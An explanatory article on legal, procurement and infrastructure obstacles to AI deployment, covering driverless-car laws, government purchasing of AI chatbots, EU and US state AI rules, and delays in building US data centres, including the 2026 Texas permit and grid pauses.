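Now that driverless cars work in some cities, where they operate depends more on the law. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, although a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation. California, Arizona, Georgia and Florida also had paid driverless services by early 2026. New York State still required a person at the wheel. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.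 Washington, D.C., allowed tests only with a person in the car.

Even with permission, Waymo has to map a city's streets, build depots and buy cars before it can offer a service there. It reached Houston, where the law had long been favourable, years after San Francisco.

### How governments buy AI

An official can try a free chatbot at home, but an American federal agency that wants to use one for its work normally has to go through several steps:

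1. The agency decides what it needs and which data the system will handle.
2. The supplier gets a security authorisation. For cloud services this usually means FedRAMP, a government-wide programme that often took a year or more. An official at the agency then has to accept the remaining risk and sign an *authority to operate*.
3. The agency holds a tender, or orders through a contract that the government has already negotiated.
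4. It signs a contract covering the price, the use of its data and what happens if it changes supplier.
5. If the system will affect people's rights or safety, the agency tests it, assesses its effects and arranges human oversight.

The Trump administration shortened some of these steps. In March 2025 it began a faster version of FedRAMP that relies more on automated checks and does not require an agency to sponsor the supplier. In August 2025 it began giving priority to widely used AI chatbots. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, negotiated bulk agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents.

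These agreements removed two obstacles, the price and most of the tendering. Agencies still had to approve each system's security, connect it to their records and train staff. A product that is nearly free in its first year can also become expensive later, because an agency whose staff depend on it has little bargaining power when the price goes up. A road agency has the same problem once a contractor's machines are on the site.

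In April 2025, the White House told agencies to remove barriers to AI and avoid dependence on one supplier. It also kept safeguards for high-impact uses, which agencies had to apply by April 2026 unless they granted a waiver. Rules from December 2025 required contracts for language models to include terms on political neutrality, so suppliers had to prove they met those terms too.

Politics can also interrupt government use of AI. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March.

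The Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The lists include pilots and do not show how many people use each system or whether services improved. Agencies told the auditors that they lacked technical staff and money, and had trouble keeping their policies up to date.

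In January 2026 the same auditors reported on AI purchasing at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and recommended that they collect and share lessons from earlier purchases. Without those lessons, agencies may repeat one another's mistakes. The General Services Administration had closed 18F, a team of technologists that helped agencies buy and build software, in March 2025. The first explanation, a shortage of skilled buyers, therefore applies to AI too, even when the product costs a dollar.

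Britain's government is more centralised but has had similar trouble. The National Audit Office reported in 2024 that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. In 2025 a parliamentary committee said that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, and that poor data and a shortage of digital skills were hindering AI adoption.

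British trials also show how the choice of measure affects the result. About 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same assistant with about 1,000 licences. Its staff liked it and said it saved time on some tasks, but the department found no robust evidence that they had become more productive.

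### Rules postponed and rules added

The European Union has postponed many of the AI Act's requirements. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until December 2027, instead of August 2026, to meet requirements on testing, records and human oversight. For AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices, the deadline is now August 2028. The changes, which also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

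The delay gives companies time to get technical standards that were not ready. This should help hospitals and employers that were waiting to find out how to comply. It will be less help to a company making scanners that last ten years, because it has to design them for the later rules anyway.

American states have meanwhile been adding AI requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law affects the release of models more than their use in offices and clinics. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal them.

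Illinois directly regulates how AI is used in therapy. Since August 2025, it has barred companies from offering AI therapy and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. Therapists in neighbouring states can buy the same software under looser rules. If they adopt AI for treatment much faster than therapists in Illinois do, the law is probably the reason; otherwise, patients, insurers or therapists' own doubts are more likely to explain the pace of adoption.

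## Power and data centres: where AI meets the old obstacles to construction

AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers, with their own cooling and power equipment. Better chips and software let the same building serve more users each year. But once it is full, serving more users takes more chips, somewhere to put them and electricity to run them, so much heavier use of AI depends on construction. The largest sites draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large reactor. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research institute Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to use 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027.

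### From empty land to a working data centre

A developer first secures land near power lines, often at several sites in case one fails. The city or county then decides whether the zoning allows a data centre and issues building permits. On-site generators usually also need a state air permit.

Meanwhile, the utility studies whether its network can carry the extra load even when a line or power station fails. A data centre that needs hundreds of megawatts may require new substations or high-voltage lines, which lead to further studies and arguments over who pays, as Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* explains. Someone also has to generate the power. The cooling equipment and computers go in last.

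| Step | Recent times in the United States | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Land and local permits | Varies widely; 14 months from announcement to county approval for one Texas campus | Grid study, equipment orders |
| Grid study and connection | About 3 years in most places, 7–10 in some cities | Permits, construction |
| Transformers and switchgear | Usually over a year; over 3 years for the transformers that power stations use | Permits, construction |
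| Construction, from clearing the land | 18 months (median) | Grid connection |
| Cooling, computers and network, once the roof is on | About 5 months | Work on other buildings |

The three-year wait for power comes from Fortune (2025), and the construction time from Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. The five-month figure is a working assumption Epoch AI uses to date sites from satellite images. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that the whole process can take more than four years from the land purchase. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction.

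Suppose a developer needs 12 months for permits, 18 months for construction and 36 months for a grid connection, and applies for the permits and the connection on the day it buys the land. The building is ready after 30 months and then stands empty for six. Halving the construction time would only extend that wait to 15 months. Buildings have stood empty for lack of a connection in Santa Clara, California, where Fortune found new data centres without power.

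### Fast builds and slow ones

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Epoch AI puts the usual time for such a project at one to two years. xAI saved time by converting an empty factory and by generating much of the electricity on the site.

Its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, was scheduled to reach a gigawatt within 12 months, the fastest schedule of the five such sites that Quartz (2026) described. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the power of the site's computers as 946 megawatts, while another Epoch AI page listed 1,246 megawatts. By either figure, the site has probably passed a gigawatt when cooling is included.

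Other builders have found this speed hard to match. DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site in four months. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late, and half of the cooling units were not in place by mid-December 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the work took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

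A much larger project in southern New Mexico, for the software company Oracle, shows how permits can hold up a builder with plenty of money. The developers planned to run the campus on gas turbines split between two plants, each emitting just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The officials received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing.

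In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. In May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, began a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

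### Power without the grid

On-site generation lets a developer open a data centre without waiting for the utility to study and strengthen its network. Some sites use it temporarily, such as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which was designed to start on gas and connect to the grid later. Others are meant to stay off the grid, including a West Texas site where Chevron will supply power to Microsoft (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

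However, developers who generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. Several large manufacturers have three or four years of orders to fill for their main equipment. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators, because it cannot draw on other power stations when one of its generators breaks down.

Neighbours object to the pollution. In the spring of 2025 an environmental law group photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis, which had no air permit for them. xAI argued that temporary turbines did not need one. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue, and in July the county approved 15 turbines. xAI's speed in Memphis therefore depended partly on running turbines whose legality was disputed. It has since installed eight converted jet engines across the state border in Mississippi,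 according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear power, but most will add little electricity soon. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner then hoped to restart in 2028. Meta signed a similar agreement in 2025 for the output of an Illinois plant that was already running. The deal may keep the plant open but adds little to the supply. Google's 2024 agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power covers new reactors, the first of which is due around 2030.

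Connecting a data centre directly to an existing nuclear plant can cause its own disputes. Amazon wanted to take more power this way from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Other utilities objected that their customers would pay more of the cost of the grid, and FERC rejected the arrangement in November 2024. Amazon and the plant's owner changed the contract in 2025 so that the power would travel over the grid.

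### The Texas pauses

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the main Texas grid. He told regulators to ask about tax breaks, electricity, water, noise and ownership (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first group study of large users the same day. It also stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to start receiving power.

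The order did not cover the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) noted that sites relying entirely on their own power might also be exempt. On 21 September Abbott closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data centre permits until the audit was finished. The agency's automated system kept approving some construction permits anyway, so officials shut it down and went back to paper applications.

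Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities, and the agency began issuing permits again. The first known permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

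National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that Texas had ended its pause on grid connections, although some news reports said the state had lifted it altogether. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office in January, though Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval.

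The pause affected far less real construction than developers had proposed in their requests to ERCOT, which totalled more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the record demand in Texas. Many developers had little more than a preliminary plan, and some had applied for the same project in several places. A 2025 state law now requires applicants to prove control of a site and pay a study fee of at least $100,000. In September 2026 ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 from the group study.

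Developers also had little reason to help regulators before the audit. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that when the state utility commission surveyed 377 data-centre companies earlier in the year, only 28 replied. Once a grid connection depended on answering, 95% of the audited projects responded to a survey of more than 250 questions. But by 3 December only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

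### Local bans and federal orders

Local opposition has spread quickly. At least 50 of Indiana's 92 counties had restricted data centres by October 2026, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). Most had passed temporary moratoria, and the others had banned data centres or regulated them more strictly. Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that voters supported tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided in 2026 by 4 November. Memphis, where xAI built Colossus quickly, adopted a 135-day pause in October.

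Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and many doubt that they will get much in return. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life of people living nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in August. Only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable with one in their area.

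So far these local restrictions have delayed little construction. SemiAnalysis compared more than 300 local moratoria with individual projects and found that they and New York's statewide pause would probably delay only about 2.3 gigawatts, while it expects 38 gigawatts to open in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). Moratoria rarely cancel existing approvals, and many will expire before a developer needs a permit. Michigan had 45 moratoria, but they affected almost none of the projects SemiAnalysis tracks.

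This count leaves out the Texas permit pause and restrictions adopted later in the autumn. It also can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The restrictions may affect where companies build more than how much they build.

The federal government has tried to speed up construction, but it does not control local zoning. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. In October the Energy Department asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large users to high-voltage lines, with quicker studies for those willing to cut their demand when power is short. State regulators objected that they, not FERC, are responsible for connecting customers. Easier federal permits would most help projects such as the New Mexico pipeline, which need federal approval.

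### What ready money can buy

The first explanation for slow deployment, poor public purchasing, largely doesn't apply to data centres, because private companies specify and buy them. These companies can order transformers before they have a permit and pay deposits of 10–15% to reserve on-site generators. This puts them ahead of poorer buyers but does not immediately increase supply. A new factory takes two or three years to build, so the fourth explanation, engineering and economics, fits the equipment shortages well. Weak state capacity still matters at the grid operator, which has to separate serious projects from speculative ones before it can plan new lines.

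Veto points cause less trouble for data centres than for railways, because a railway needs every parcel along its route, while a data centre needs only one suitable site. If a developer has five possible sites, each with an independent 50% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 97%. A statewide pause is more serious because it can block every site in the state. Projects that need long pipelines or power lines also lose much of this advantage, as Oracle found in New Mexico.

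The third explanation, fear of blame, gives grid operators a reason to be careful. More than 200 Texans died after a winter storm cut power in February 2021, whereas few people would notice if a data centre opened a year late. But fear of a blackout does not explain why Texas resumed issuing permits before ERCOT had reported its findings. The timing suggests that electoral politics mattered too.

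### Capacity promised and delivered

American data centres are growing quickly despite these obstacles. Their use of grid power rose by roughly 13 gigawatts (25%) in 2025, to about 64 gigawatts, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That total includes ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI.

The largest AI projects have delivered only a small part of what their backers promised. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Epoch AI projected that Stargate's American sites would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026. By November the computers at the Abilene site could draw 0.824 gigawatts, about a tenth of the projected total. OpenAI had also pulled out of a planned expansion there.

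More than a quarter of the 110 data centre projects due in 2025 opened late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Claims that half of those due in 2026 would be late or cancelled are harder to trust. They came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which counted about 12 gigawatts due that year and only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest builders alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, and that many of the remaining projects had been announced without land, finance or equipment. Their own forecast for 2026 had hardly changed in six months.

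Forecasters disagree more about 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts and says buildings are already going up for 22 of them. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, expects only a little over 20 gigawatts. SynMax also found that about 20 of the 37 gigawatts in another industry forecast were on sites where land clearing had not begun by 4 August 2026. At the median pace of 18 months, a site where clearing began the next day would open in February 2028.
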